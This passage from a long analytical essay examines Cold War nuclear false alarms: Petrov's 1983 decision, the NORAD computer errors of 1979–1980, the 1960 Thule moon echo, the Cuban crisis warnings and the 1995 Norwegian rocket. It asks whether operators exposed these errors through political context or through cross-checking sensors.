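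Radar is a stranger case. Several accounts list the silence of the ground radars among his reasons, but those radars could detect warheads only as they rose above the horizon, at most about 15 minutes before impact. For a missile with a 30-minute flight, that means no detection for roughly the first 15 minutes. Petrov made up his mind in under five. At that point the radars would have been silent whether or not an attack was under way, so their silence had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have moved him at all. It became strong evidence only later, while he was waiting. (The Soviet Union also built radars that could in principle detect launches from beyond the horizon, but Podvig found that they never played a significant part in early warning.)

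Petrov's gut feeling probably doesn't belong on the list as a separate item. It may have come from his knowledge of the system, since someone who has spent years tuning a program may well sense that its output is wrong before he can say why. It could also have been ordinary disbelief, which would have been just as strong if the missiles had been real.

Petrov was never sure whether the attack was real. He put the odds at 50–50, both to the BBC and in an interview in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015). He probably meant only that he didn't know, because 50–50 is a surprisingly high probability of attack if taken literally. If he gave the small number of missiles the likelihood ratio of 0.02 used in the earlier worked example, he must have started at 50 to 1, or a 98% chance that the attack was real, to end at even odds. Allowing for the observers as well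 would require an even higher starting probability.

Petrov reported a malfunction even though he thought the odds of an attack were about even. An officer who does that is also weighing the consequences of each possible mistake. So part of what Petrov added to the computer's output may have been caution about starting a war, rather than knowledge the computer lacked.

### Did the political situation help?

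None of these reasons came from the political context, which made an attack look more plausible that night because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Hardliners in the Kremlin were increasingly convinced that an American attack was imminent, according to GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017).

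The fear persisted into the following year. In a secret letter of September 1984, published by the National Security Archive (2018), the head of the KGB repeated that the agency's "most important" task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike." An officer who shared this fear would have started with a prior probability of attack close to the one in the earlier crisis example, where a single alarm raises the probability to 91%.

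Petrov's remark about five missiles was about how a war would start, and it would have applied equally whether US-Soviet relations were friendly or hostile. He may have thought the Americans less dangerous than his leaders did, but he didn't give the BBC that reason.

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites Petrov's case when arguing that people can draw on "a multitude of contextual factors" to assess an adversary's intent. People can do this, but Petrov is a poor example because he judged the size of the supposed attack and the quality of his equipment. If he had relied on Moscow's assessment of American intent, he would have had more reason to believe the alarm.

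### "Launch" or "flash"

Horowitz and colleagues are more persuasive about the screen. The satellite had measured a flash of infrared light, which the computer interpreted as a missile, but the screen showed only the interpretation, "launch". They think such a display encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The word "flash" would have been more transparent, because it would have reminded the officer that somebody still had to work out what caused the light.

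The rating of "highest" reliability had a similar problem. If all the checks drew on the same satellite's data, passing them showed that the light closely resembled a rocket plume, but couldn't rule out another cause that looked the same to the sensor, such as sunlight reflecting off clouds. As the reports accumulated, the system changed its warning from "launch" to "missile strike". All five detections came from a single alignment of the sun, the clouds and the satellite, so they were much weaker evidence than five independent detections would have been.

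Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that raw measurements take the officer an extra step to interpret. That could be a serious drawback with a few minutes to decide, and an officer who sees "flash" on most shifts might stop paying attention to it. Still, Oko's operators didn't have to choose between raw measurements and the computer's conclusion, since the observers already had pictures from the satellite. But the procedure ranked the computer's conclusion above what the observers saw. Podvig writes on the website of his Russian Nuclear Forces Project that the designers took particular pride in having computers make the assessment instead of people, and he thinks it took courage for Petrov to contradict them.

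The display did not mislead Petrov, so we can't use his case to estimate how often such wording misleads people. He was also an engineer who worked on the software. He believed that his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have reported an attack.

### What would have happened otherwise?

Bruce Blair thought Soviet leaders would have retaliated if their officers had reported an attack. In a television interview in 2000, quoted by Bright Star Sound, he called the incident "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war." Most popular accounts agree with him, and the BBC describes retaliation as almost certain.

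Podvig disagrees. He thinks Petrov made a good call under pressure and deserves the praise for it, but that nobody would have fired missiles because of a satellite alarm. In his description of the Soviet procedure, a great deal had to happen between an alarm and a launch:

1. The alarm went to the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, where officers could check it against other information.
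2. If the General Staff accepted it, the duty officer there set up a conference call with the political and military leadership. The General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone.
3. The leaders could then issue a "preliminary command". In peacetime the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made it possible to send one.
4. The General Staff waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
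5. Only then could the leaders order a launch, and they could still decide against it.

On this account, the Soviet Union would wait for explosions before launching, a safeguard that launch on warning gives up. Podvig attributes this choice partly to the lack of forward radars like the American ones in Greenland and England, which would have left Soviet leaders too little time to decide before the first warheads landed. He adds that they expected enough of their missiles to survive for retaliation. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

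Much of the evidence for this comes from Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked on Soviet weapons programmes since the 1960s. He wrote comments by hand in a copy of a book on Russian nuclear forces that Podvig had edited. In these notes, published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Khromov stated that leaders could order a strike during an attack only after the first nuclear explosions. English-language writers often translate the Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as "launch on warning", but according to Khromov it means a strike launched when some enemy warheads have already landed and others are still on their way.

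Podvig's own earlier work shows how easily this could cause confusion. *The Operational Status of the Russian Space Based Early Warning System* (Podvig, 1994) described warning satellites as vital to this type of strike, which it called a basis of both countries' deterrence. At the time, he was apparently using the term in its usual sense.

But translation may not settle the whole disagreement. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Vladimir Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general, lists launch on warning among the three types of strike that the Cold War produced. He urges both presidents to give up strikes based on information from early-warning systems, so he clearly means a launch in response to an alarm. Podvig himself accepts that the Soviet system made this technically possible, though he thinks it would have been extremely risky. And we can't tell from the written procedure what frightened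 leaders would have done.

Podvig makes the more detailed case, which suggests that an immediate launch in September 1983 was unlikely, but the alarm could still have been dangerous. He says that the threshold for a preliminary command was "not prohibitively high", and that command would have removed a barrier to launch during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. The command would also have authorised a reserve command post to order a strike if the post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Podvig doesn't claim to know what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, and notes that Petrov didn't know either.

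His reassurance may also be out of date. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons when it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedure hasn't changed, because the geography hasn't, but he doesn't claim to be certain.

Petrov's judgement was correct whether or not it prevented a war. But if Podvig is right, it was one of several checks, and other officers with more evidence would probably have identified the false alarm later.

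### How much depends on Petrov's memory

Nearly everything we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from Petrov. Podvig calls the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents "virtually nonexistent", and most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, first made the incident public in 1993, ten years later. Petrov gave his best-known interviews after that. He might have recorded his thinking at the time in his logbook, but he failed to fill it in properly, and his superiors reprimanded him for that.

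The PIR Center, a Russian research organisation, published the most sceptical account, *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), by a graduate of its internship programme. The account identifies three points on which Petrov's story kept changing. In some interviews he said the rules forbade him to use the observers' information, while in others he said their failure to see any missiles helped him decide. He described a red button in the bunker, with no wires attached, but a retired general, Vasily Lata, insisted there had never been one. Petrov also gave different reasons for leaving the army, including his wife's health and the logbook.

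Of these, only the observers matter to what he relied on, and the two versions are compatible. The rules may have told him to ignore the observers, and he may have listened to them anyway, as the BBC interview suggests.

The PIR Center's larger objection is that Petrov's job was to report the alarm to the main warning centre, where others would check it, not to analyse it himself. Lata added that the satellites were still on trial and not yet connected to the chain of decision. This account conflicts with Podvig's history, in which the system began combat duty in 1982. Forden and his colleagues also claim that Petrov's centre had the task of validating satellite warnings. Lata was writing from memory, more than 36 years after the event.

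The PIR Center exaggerates when it calls the night "an ordinary routine moment". According to the semi-official history that Podvig cites, the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer afterwards. The PIR Center also says, without giving a source, that the army discharged Petrov for revealing the incident without permission, but Petrov told the BBC that he kept silent for ten years.

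Petrov's accounts also differ on timing. He told the Russian news agency TASS that he called his command after two minutes, consistent with Hoffman's figure of less than five, while Russia Matters gives him ten minutes to decide. If he called within five minutes, the lack of radar confirmation cannot have been a good reason for the call. He may later have remembered what he learned during the long wait as something he already knew when he called.

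## How did American officers recognise the false alarms of 1979 and 1980?

According to memos American officials wrote within days or weeks of the false alarms, duty officers mostly recognised the errors by looking at a second display or telephoning someone who had one, and they seldom had to judge Soviet intentions. Petrov, by contrast, explained his decision years after the event.

### A simulated attack in November 1979

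On 9 November 1979, screens inside Cheyenne Mountain, at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon showed the same massive Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles coming from submarines alone. According to the U.S. Space Force, engineers had planned to test new warning software by simulating a world war on an off-line backup system. Somehow the simulated launches entered the live display.

NORAD's investigators spent four months on the 1979 failure and could not reproduce it. In a letter to the Air Force chief of staff, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The usual explanation, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, is still that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's officers had wanted a separate computer for testing, but they told Senator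 Hart that they had not received the money.

Harold Brown gave President Carter the official account in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed something was wrong, because some of their data came straight from the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the submarine missiles. The officers held a threat assessment conference and judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm.

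It mattered that the sensors were working, because a broken radar shows nothing whether or not missiles are coming. In the earlier worked example, the satellites miss 1% of attacks and the radars miss 5%. If those failures are independent, both will miss only 1 attack in 2,000. Even an officer who initially thought an attack 91% likely would lower that estimate to about 0.5% if neither system detected anything.

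Petrov doubted his alarm because it showed only five missiles, but the American screens showed what officers expected a full-scale attack to look like. Anyone who judged the American alarms by the size of the attack would have believed them.

NORAD launched ten fighters before the all-clear. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a President would direct a nuclear war, took off without the President. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces.

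### Did NORAD conclude that an attack was under way?

The National Security Archive seems to contradict Brown in the headline of a 2020 posting. It states that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". If that is correct, NORAD reached the wrong conclusion after the conference had already dismissed the threat.

The headline may have omitted the word "no". NORAD's own history, in the Federation of American Scientists' *NORAD Selected Chronology*, also gives about eight minutes, but as the time NORAD took to become confident that "no strategic attack was underway". The headline ends with the same three words but has the opposite meaning.

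Other evidence favours NORAD's version. Its officers told Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. Nobody called a missile attack conference, and Brown wrote that the officers had considered one unnecessary. But Brown and NORAD both had an interest in making the episode look well handled, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

The difference between six minutes and eight is less troubling. Brown may have timed the conference's judgement, while NORAD timed its own formal assessment.

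### Tests and real missiles in March 1980

Brown assured Carter that this could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data entered the live system twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, the computer at a new West Coast radar processed a simulated target as real. On 6 March, a satellite ground station in Australia sent out test data as real because of a mix-up over a switch.

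Brown had been wrong about a repeat, but the precautions worked. Before the test on 6 March, the organisers had given all participants 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights in NORAD's command post and opened a telephone line to everyone receiving the data. Because officers knew that a test was running, they could explain the missiles from system knowledge, without any special insight.

About a week later, the Soviet Union fired real missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. Launches from there were not unusual, but the system calculated a "fan" of possible landing points for each missile, and one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined the threat assessment conference within a minute of its start. The President's command aircraft had already begun to roll. Five minutes later,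 officers established that the missiles' landing points were in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory, and ended the conference. Odom described the conference the next day in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980).

The missiles in this alarm were real, so checking a second sensor would not have resolved it. The officers needed to know where the missiles were going, and could find out by tracking them for a few more minutes. They knew that the Soviet Union often launched missiles from the Kurils, which was a reason for calm, but Odom still thought that calling the conference had been prudent.

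Hart and Goldwater date these launches to 15 March, while Odom puts the conference at 9:32 p.m. on 14 March. Both dates are probably right, since 9:32 p.m. in Washington was 2:32 a.m. the next day in Greenwich Mean Time, which the military used in its records. The senators count four missiles and Odom two, perhaps because he included only those the conference discussed.

### Twos in place of zeros

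The false alarms of June 1980 came from a message that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the device that prepared these messages failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. A report of 000 missiles could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the error.

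The fault appeared for six seconds on 28 May, too briefly for anyone to react, and returned at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter, gives most of the times in this table.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | It orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
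| 6 | Its screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have already landed, and a threat assessment conference begins |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

When the first missiles appeared, Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of them. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

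- The sensors had detected no missiles. Their readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so officers suspected an error from the beginning, according to Brown.
- The missiles followed no logical pattern. Counts jumped to figures such as 200 and 2,020. The 220 missiles that had "landed" would have needed about half an hour to fly from the Soviet Union, and nobody had reported an explosion.
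- Different command posts had different numbers. Strategic Air Command's screen had shown missiles for about ten minutes before the Pentagon's showed any.

Stopping the response took longer than recognising the error. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), records that the Atlantic Command also wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles.

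The President's command aircraft also taxied into position for take-off. The senior watch officer held it there because the missiles had already disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later.

To find the fault, NORAD restored its computers to their 3 June configuration and installed a program to catch the error if it recurred. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the program failed to stop it. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and bomber crews started their engines again.

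The officers were better prepared this time because the command posts had agreed to keep a secure telephone line open between them. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that no threat assessment conference was needed and that the President's command aircraft stayed where it was. Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 17 minutes, about half the time it had taken on 3 June.

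### The night call to Brzezinski

One of these alarms nearly reached the President, as Robert Gates recounts in his memoir. At 3 a.m., Odom telephoned Brzezinski to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to correct the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States would have to strike back. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to report that other warning systems had detected no launches.

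The National Security Archive (2012) dates this call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates's account supports the November date because he says someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, and nobody blamed a tape for the June alarm.

Most of the other details fit June better:

- The June alarm began shortly before 3 a.m. In a contemporary press report, NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), officials said that the November alarm came in the "morning" and was not urgent enough to notify top officials. This is weak evidence, because 3 a.m. is also morning, and officials may have wanted to conceal the call.
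- The figure of 2,200 consists of 2s and zeros, like the false counts in June. It is also close to the total of the 200 and 2,020 missiles on Strategic Air Command's screen that night. The Archive's figure for November is 1,400.
- Brzezinski asked Odom to confirm that Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Its crews started their engines in June, but Brown said that no nuclear-armed aircraft were involved in November.
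- The Archive's 2020 posting quotes Odom as saying that he had monitored the conference call on 3 June and found it "eerie".

In November, Carter wrote on Brown's memo that the false alarm "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. This may be another clue, because the comment would be slightly odd if his national security adviser had been awake and about to call him, though possibly nobody told Carter afterwards.

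June is therefore the more likely date, but Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story in a book published in 1996, and either man could have merged several alarms. Odom had received another night call at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. He wrote that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon had told him a radar had reported a missile heading for the sea off Oregon (Odom, 1979). The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

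The call to Brzezinski, whether it came in November 1979 or June 1980, suggests that context can be lost as a warning is passed to senior officials. On both occasions, duty officers had reasons to doubt the alarm within a minute or two. If Gates's account is accurate, Brzezinski heard the number of missiles well before he heard those doubts. Until then, he knew less than the duty officers about whether the screens were right, even though he knew more about world politics.

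### Which checks worked, and could software have made them?

Officers recognised the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 mainly by cross-checking. They compared NORAD's display with the sensor data, and in June they also compared one command post's numbers with another's. Their expectations of what an attack would look like helped in June, when the missile counts made no sense, but not in November, when the simulated attack was realistic.

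Officers' knowledge of the system helped in March and again on 6 June, when they had already seen the same fault. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) gives another example. On 21 June 1978, an alarm came from a radar that would be one of the last sensors to detect an attack. This made an attack very unlikely from the start, and NORAD found a computer error within seven minutes.

Neither Brown nor the senators cited the political situation as a reason for rejecting any of these alarms. Relations with Moscow were in any case worse in June 1980 than in November 1979, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in between.

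Software could have made nearly all the successful checks. A program can test whether the sensors are working and whether they have detected the missiles shown on the screen. It can reject a missile count that changes in an impossible way, or a report of an intercontinental missile landing too soon after launch. It can also compare the numbers at two command posts, if someone builds a link for the purpose.

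Engineers automated some of this in 1980. Hart and Goldwater list the main repairs:

- New programs traced each message through NORAD's system to make sure that what went out matched what had gone in.
- A new display showed NORAD what it was sending to the other command posts, which it had previously had no way of seeing.
- The routine message that checked the lines no longer contained any numbers of missiles. If NORAD's system sent a message that did contain them, an alarm went off in its command post.
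- Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' first.

NORAD also switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and in September it opened a separate test facility outside Cheyenne Mountain. The new rule for Strategic Air Command is perhaps the most revealing change, because its officers could already have compared the two sets of data on 3 June, but their instructions told them to get the bombers ready first. The crews started their engines because of a deliberate policy of protecting the bombers early, which didn't require anyone to believe the display.

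The repairs also show why automatic checks can't fully replace people. The program installed after 3 June was supposed to catch one known fault, but it missed that fault three days later. Investigators then blamed the chip but could not make it fail again in tests. Before June, nobody had written a check for a message that changed after leaving the main computer, presumably because nobody had thought of it. The officers could still deal with such a message by telephoning NORAD and asking what was on its screen. People were most useful the first time a fault occurred, before engineers understood it well enough to write a good program that could check for it every time.

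### Were the human safeguards good enough?

Brown was largely reassured in November. He told Carter that the system had worked as designed and that people could override the computer's mistakes. By June he had less confidence in the computers and called the situation "very serious", but he still trusted the staff. In another memo to Carter, quoted by Time, he wrote that there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data.

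Hart and Goldwater broadly agreed. They wrote that the electronic part of the system had produced wrong information and that "the human part correctly evaluated it". They thought the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. They also defended the order to start the bombers' engines, arguing that bombers have only a few minutes to escape an attack and that sending them on a mission would have required many more decisions by senior leaders.

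But the senators were uneasy about what happened after the officers had recognised the error. They found "an air of confusion" while people searched for the source of the error, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if it had followed stray data. Ending the conference on 3 June took 32 minutes, while a submarine-launched missile might land in 12. The sensors that showed the alarm was false should also have detected real missiles, but someone would still have had to notice them and convince colleagues who had just learned to distrust their screens. A checklist would help, but the senators doubted that anyone could write one for every scenario.

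Brown had a similar worry, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one.

According to the National Security Archive's summary, Scott Sagan argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the real problem was the design of the command system. He treats the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that should be expected in any system this complex. He also thinks officials had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

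Sagan is right about the design. NORAD was testing software on its live system, its routine message looked like an attack warning, and NORAD could not see what it was sending. His claim that officials were reluctant to learn is less convincing. They corrected all three problems in 1980, although only after several more false alarms, and Brown repeatedly warned Carter to expect others. But Brown's "no chance" does suggest he believed that people were foolproof, though he accepted that computers could fail.

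Besides the danger of a false alarm during a political crisis, Sagan raised the possibility of one during a Soviet missile test. If the launches of March 1980 had taken place during the simulated attack of November 1979, the satellites would have detected real missiles while the screens showed hundreds more. The officers would probably still have noticed that most of the missiles were missing from the sensors' data. But they could no longer have dismissed the attack on the grounds that the sensors had detected nothing, and it would have been much harder to judge the warning in the few minutes they had.

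Bruce Blair criticised the war plan more than he did the officers, because he thought launch on warning had weakened an older safeguard. He wrote that warning failures continued after 1980, though without setting off alerts. Critics like him think a false warning is dangerous mainly because missiles are ready to launch almost instantly, which is one of the arguments for taking Minuteman missiles off high alert.

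Odom reached a similar conclusion inside the White House. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written in June 1980, he argued that the military should not review the problem alone and proposed an outside commission. He also wanted a command system that could survive a large attack and let the President respond "at a time of our choosing", without depending on the five or ten minutes that NORAD could provide.

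The repairs and Brown's confidence in his staff did not address how the alerts might look from Moscow. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might detect American forces preparing for an attack and ready their own. One official would not rule it out, and could only hope that the Soviet Union had "the safeguards we do".

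## Has the political situation ever exposed a false alarm?

The standard example of an officer who cited world politics to explain his decision about a missile warning is Roy Slemon, a Canadian air marshal and NORAD's deputy commander in October 1960. When a new radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack, Slemon supposedly asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York, attending the United Nations, and Slemon thought the Soviets were very unlikely to start a war that could kill him there. Neither Petrov nor the American officers of 1979 and 1980 cited world politics to explain their decisions.

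### The moon over Greenland

The radar at Thule had detected the rising moon. It had been working for less than a week. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues) dates its start to 30 September. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, but apparently nobody had considered the moon.

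A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An object 3,000 miles away, roughly the limit of the Thule radar's intended range, returns an echo in about 0.03 seconds. The moon is 240,000 miles away, so its echo took 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, and the equipment apparently matched the echo to a recent pulse and measured the delay from that pulse, which made the moon look like something about 2,200 miles away.

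Annie Jacobsen tells the Khrushchev story in *The Pentagon's Brain* (2015). The colonel on duty could not reach NORAD's commander, who was on a flight, so he called Slemon. The alert had reached the highest of five levels by the time the call went through. NORAD's intelligence chief, Harris Hull, joined the call and told Slemon where Khrushchev was. Slemon also asked whether there was any intelligence pointing to a coming attack, and Hull said no. Slemon stopped the escalation and had someone contact the radar station directly.

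The story is probably much older than Jacobsen's book. It most likely comes from John Hubbell's article "You Are Under Attack!", which Reader's Digest published in April 1961, six months after the alarm. Hubbell wrote early enough to have spoken to the people involved, but a dramatic magazine article is weaker evidence than the memos officials wrote within days of the 1979 and 1980 alarms.

In a 1975 study for the Defense Department, secret at the time, Wainstein and colleagues give a different reason for rejecting the alarm, which is that the system had predicted no impact points. They don't mention Khrushchev, but their account of the incident is only a few sentences long, so the omission doesn't prove much. Time's *Television Actuals*, a Kennedy-era review of a CBS programme that re-created the night, doesn't mention him either, and also has the commander deciding after the computers showed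 no point of origin and no impact points. A scriptwriter would have had good reason to use the line about Khrushchev, although the reviewer might have left it out.

The computers might have failed to predict some impact points because Thule did not yet have its tracking radar, which was meant to reduce false alarms and help work out where missiles would land. Ray dates the start of the radar's construction to that same month. However, the scanning radars could already supply enough data for a rough trajectory, so a real attack would probably have produced at least some predicted impact points.

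Gene McManus, a former Thule technician, wrote in Radomes' *BMEWS* that the angles, speeds and Doppler readings (changes in frequency caused by motion) also did not fit a real threat. He worked on the tracking radar, so he probably arrived after the alarm and heard this from colleagues. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the engineer Brainerd Holmes, says that Holmes, who had run the radar project, worked out the cause at home when someone described the signals to him by telephone. He needed expert knowledge of the radar system to do this, and no fact about Soviet politics could have replaced it.

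Engineers then built a device they called the "Moon Gater". When the moon was due to rise in front of the radar, the device changed the receivers' frequency every second and a half. A missile's echo would return almost immediately, before the change, while the moon's would arrive too late for the receivers to pick it up.

### How the story grew

Later accounts of the 1960 alarm agree that the moon caused it but disagree about almost everything else. The number of missiles the radar reported is one in *4-Minute Nightmare*, a press report from about a year later, dozens in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, more than a hundred in the CBS programme, and nearly a thousand in Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*. A 1973 book, quoted on Det danske Fredsakademi's *Alice in Wonderland* page, describes crews fuelling missiles and includes an officer's recollection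 that "fingers were definitely placed on buttons." Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, noticed that officers calmly check the system in some accounts and come close to panic in others.

Today I Found Out gives several extra reasons for Slemon's doubt, and two of them are suspect. One is that the radars in Alaska and England could not confirm the attack, but neither was operating yet. The other is that American intelligence knew of only four Soviet intercontinental missiles. Four may be the true number, but Ray cites earlier intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union would be able to launch 100 by 1960, and that autumn John F. Kennedy was campaigning on the claim that the United States had fallen behind in missiles. An officer on duty that night could not have ruled out an attack by a hundred missiles.

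The danger of an immediate war was also smaller than most retellings suggest. American retaliation in 1960 depended mainly on bombers, which commanders could launch and then recall. *4-Minute Nightmare*, which is mostly about a different alert, estimates that there were at least two hours to check a warning before a final order to attack.

If Slemon did ask about Khrushchev, it was a sensible question. If the visit made a deliberate attack 50 times less likely (a likelihood ratio of 0.02), it would reduce the probability of attack in the earlier crisis example from 91% to 17%. That is a large change for one fact, but 17% is still too high to dismiss the warning, and the visit was not evidence against an accidental launch.

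Other political facts could have made the alarm seem more credible. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May, and Khrushchev had walked out of a summit in protest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, the American defense secretary was worried enough to raise the alert level. I can't say the Khrushchev detail was invented, but the better-documented reasons for dismissing the alarm all concern the radar data.

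 Khrushchev's visit probably supported the decision, then, without being needed for it.

### October 1962

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the political situation made an attack easier to believe. On 22 October, President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. So American officers were watching for even a single missile, a launch Petrov would have thought too small to be an attack.

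The false warnings of that week remained almost unknown for many years, according to the National Security Archive. Scott Sagan reconstructed them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

| Date | The alarm | The cause | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October | A klaxon in Wisconsin orders nuclear-armed fighters to take off | A guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm | Officers called Minnesota, and one drove onto the runway to stop the planes |
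| 26 October | A radar in New Jersey detects a missile off Florida | An American test launch that nobody had announced to the crew | Tracking showed it was heading away |
| 28 October, about 9 a.m. | The same radar reports a missile from Cuba about to hit the Tampa area | Operators were running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon | Nothing exploded at the predicted time |
| 28 October, late afternoon | A radar in Texas reports two missiles over Georgia | A satellite | No missiles landed |

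The fighter pilots in Wisconsin knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so when the klaxon went off, they assumed that war had begun. Their reasoning was sound, but it depended on the klaxon working properly.

The Tampa alarm left almost no time for analysis, because a missile from Cuba would arrive within minutes. NORAD could confirm that nothing had exploded with the Bomb Alarm System, a network of optical sensors that, according to Wainstein and colleagues, could detect and locate nuclear explosions. At about the same time, Radio Moscow was broadcasting Khrushchev's agreement to withdraw the missiles. An officer who had heard this news would have had a strong political reason to doubt the warning, but one who hadn't would have thought the crisis was still unresolved.

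Political context exposed none of these four errors. People corrected them by making a telephone call, tracking an object or waiting for an explosion that did not happen.

### A research rocket and a briefcase

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, on Norway's northwestern coast, to study the northern lights. It was larger and flew higher than earlier research rockets from the same range. A Russian radar crew near Murmansk thought its climb looked like that of a Trident missile from an American submarine.

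Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. It would have helped them more than any political insight because, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, a scheduled launch is easy to verify and explains the whole signal.

Under Petrov's rule about numbers, an officer would have dismissed a single missile at once. But Russian officers also had to consider that one warhead, exploding high above the country, could disable their radars before a larger attack. A submarine off Norway would have been well placed to fire it. A single missile could therefore suggest a false alarm or the start of a war, depending on what the officer believed about American plans.

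The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. According to IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), Yeltsin reported that the launch led him to activate Russia's mobile nuclear command system, the "nuclear briefcase". The briefcase connects the president with senior commanders and lets him authorise a strike, but opening it does not launch any weapons. Meanwhile, the radar crews kept tracking the rocket, and it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The alert lasted about eight minutes. The rocket came down near Svalbard 24 minutes after launch.

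Today I Found Out describes this as probably the closest call in history, and says Yeltsin started to enter launch codes while his advisers urged him to strike. According to IPS, Yeltsin himself reported taking a much smaller step. He also had a motive to make the incident sound dramatic, since his army was fighting a difficult and unpopular war in Chechnya and he could present himself as firmly in command.

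If Russia still followed the Soviet procedure that Podvig describes, Yeltsin had only got as far as conferring with his commanders, several steps short of a launch. Dvorkin's account gives more reason to worry. But even on the less alarming reading, a warning about a research rocket that Norway had announced in advance reached the president's briefcase in a year when relations with Washington were fairly good.

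Those relations may have made Yeltsin and his commanders more willing to wait. It's a plausible explanation, and Blair made the same point about the years after the Cold War in general. Political context probably supported the decision to wait, but it took tracking to establish where the rocket would land.

### What the record can measure

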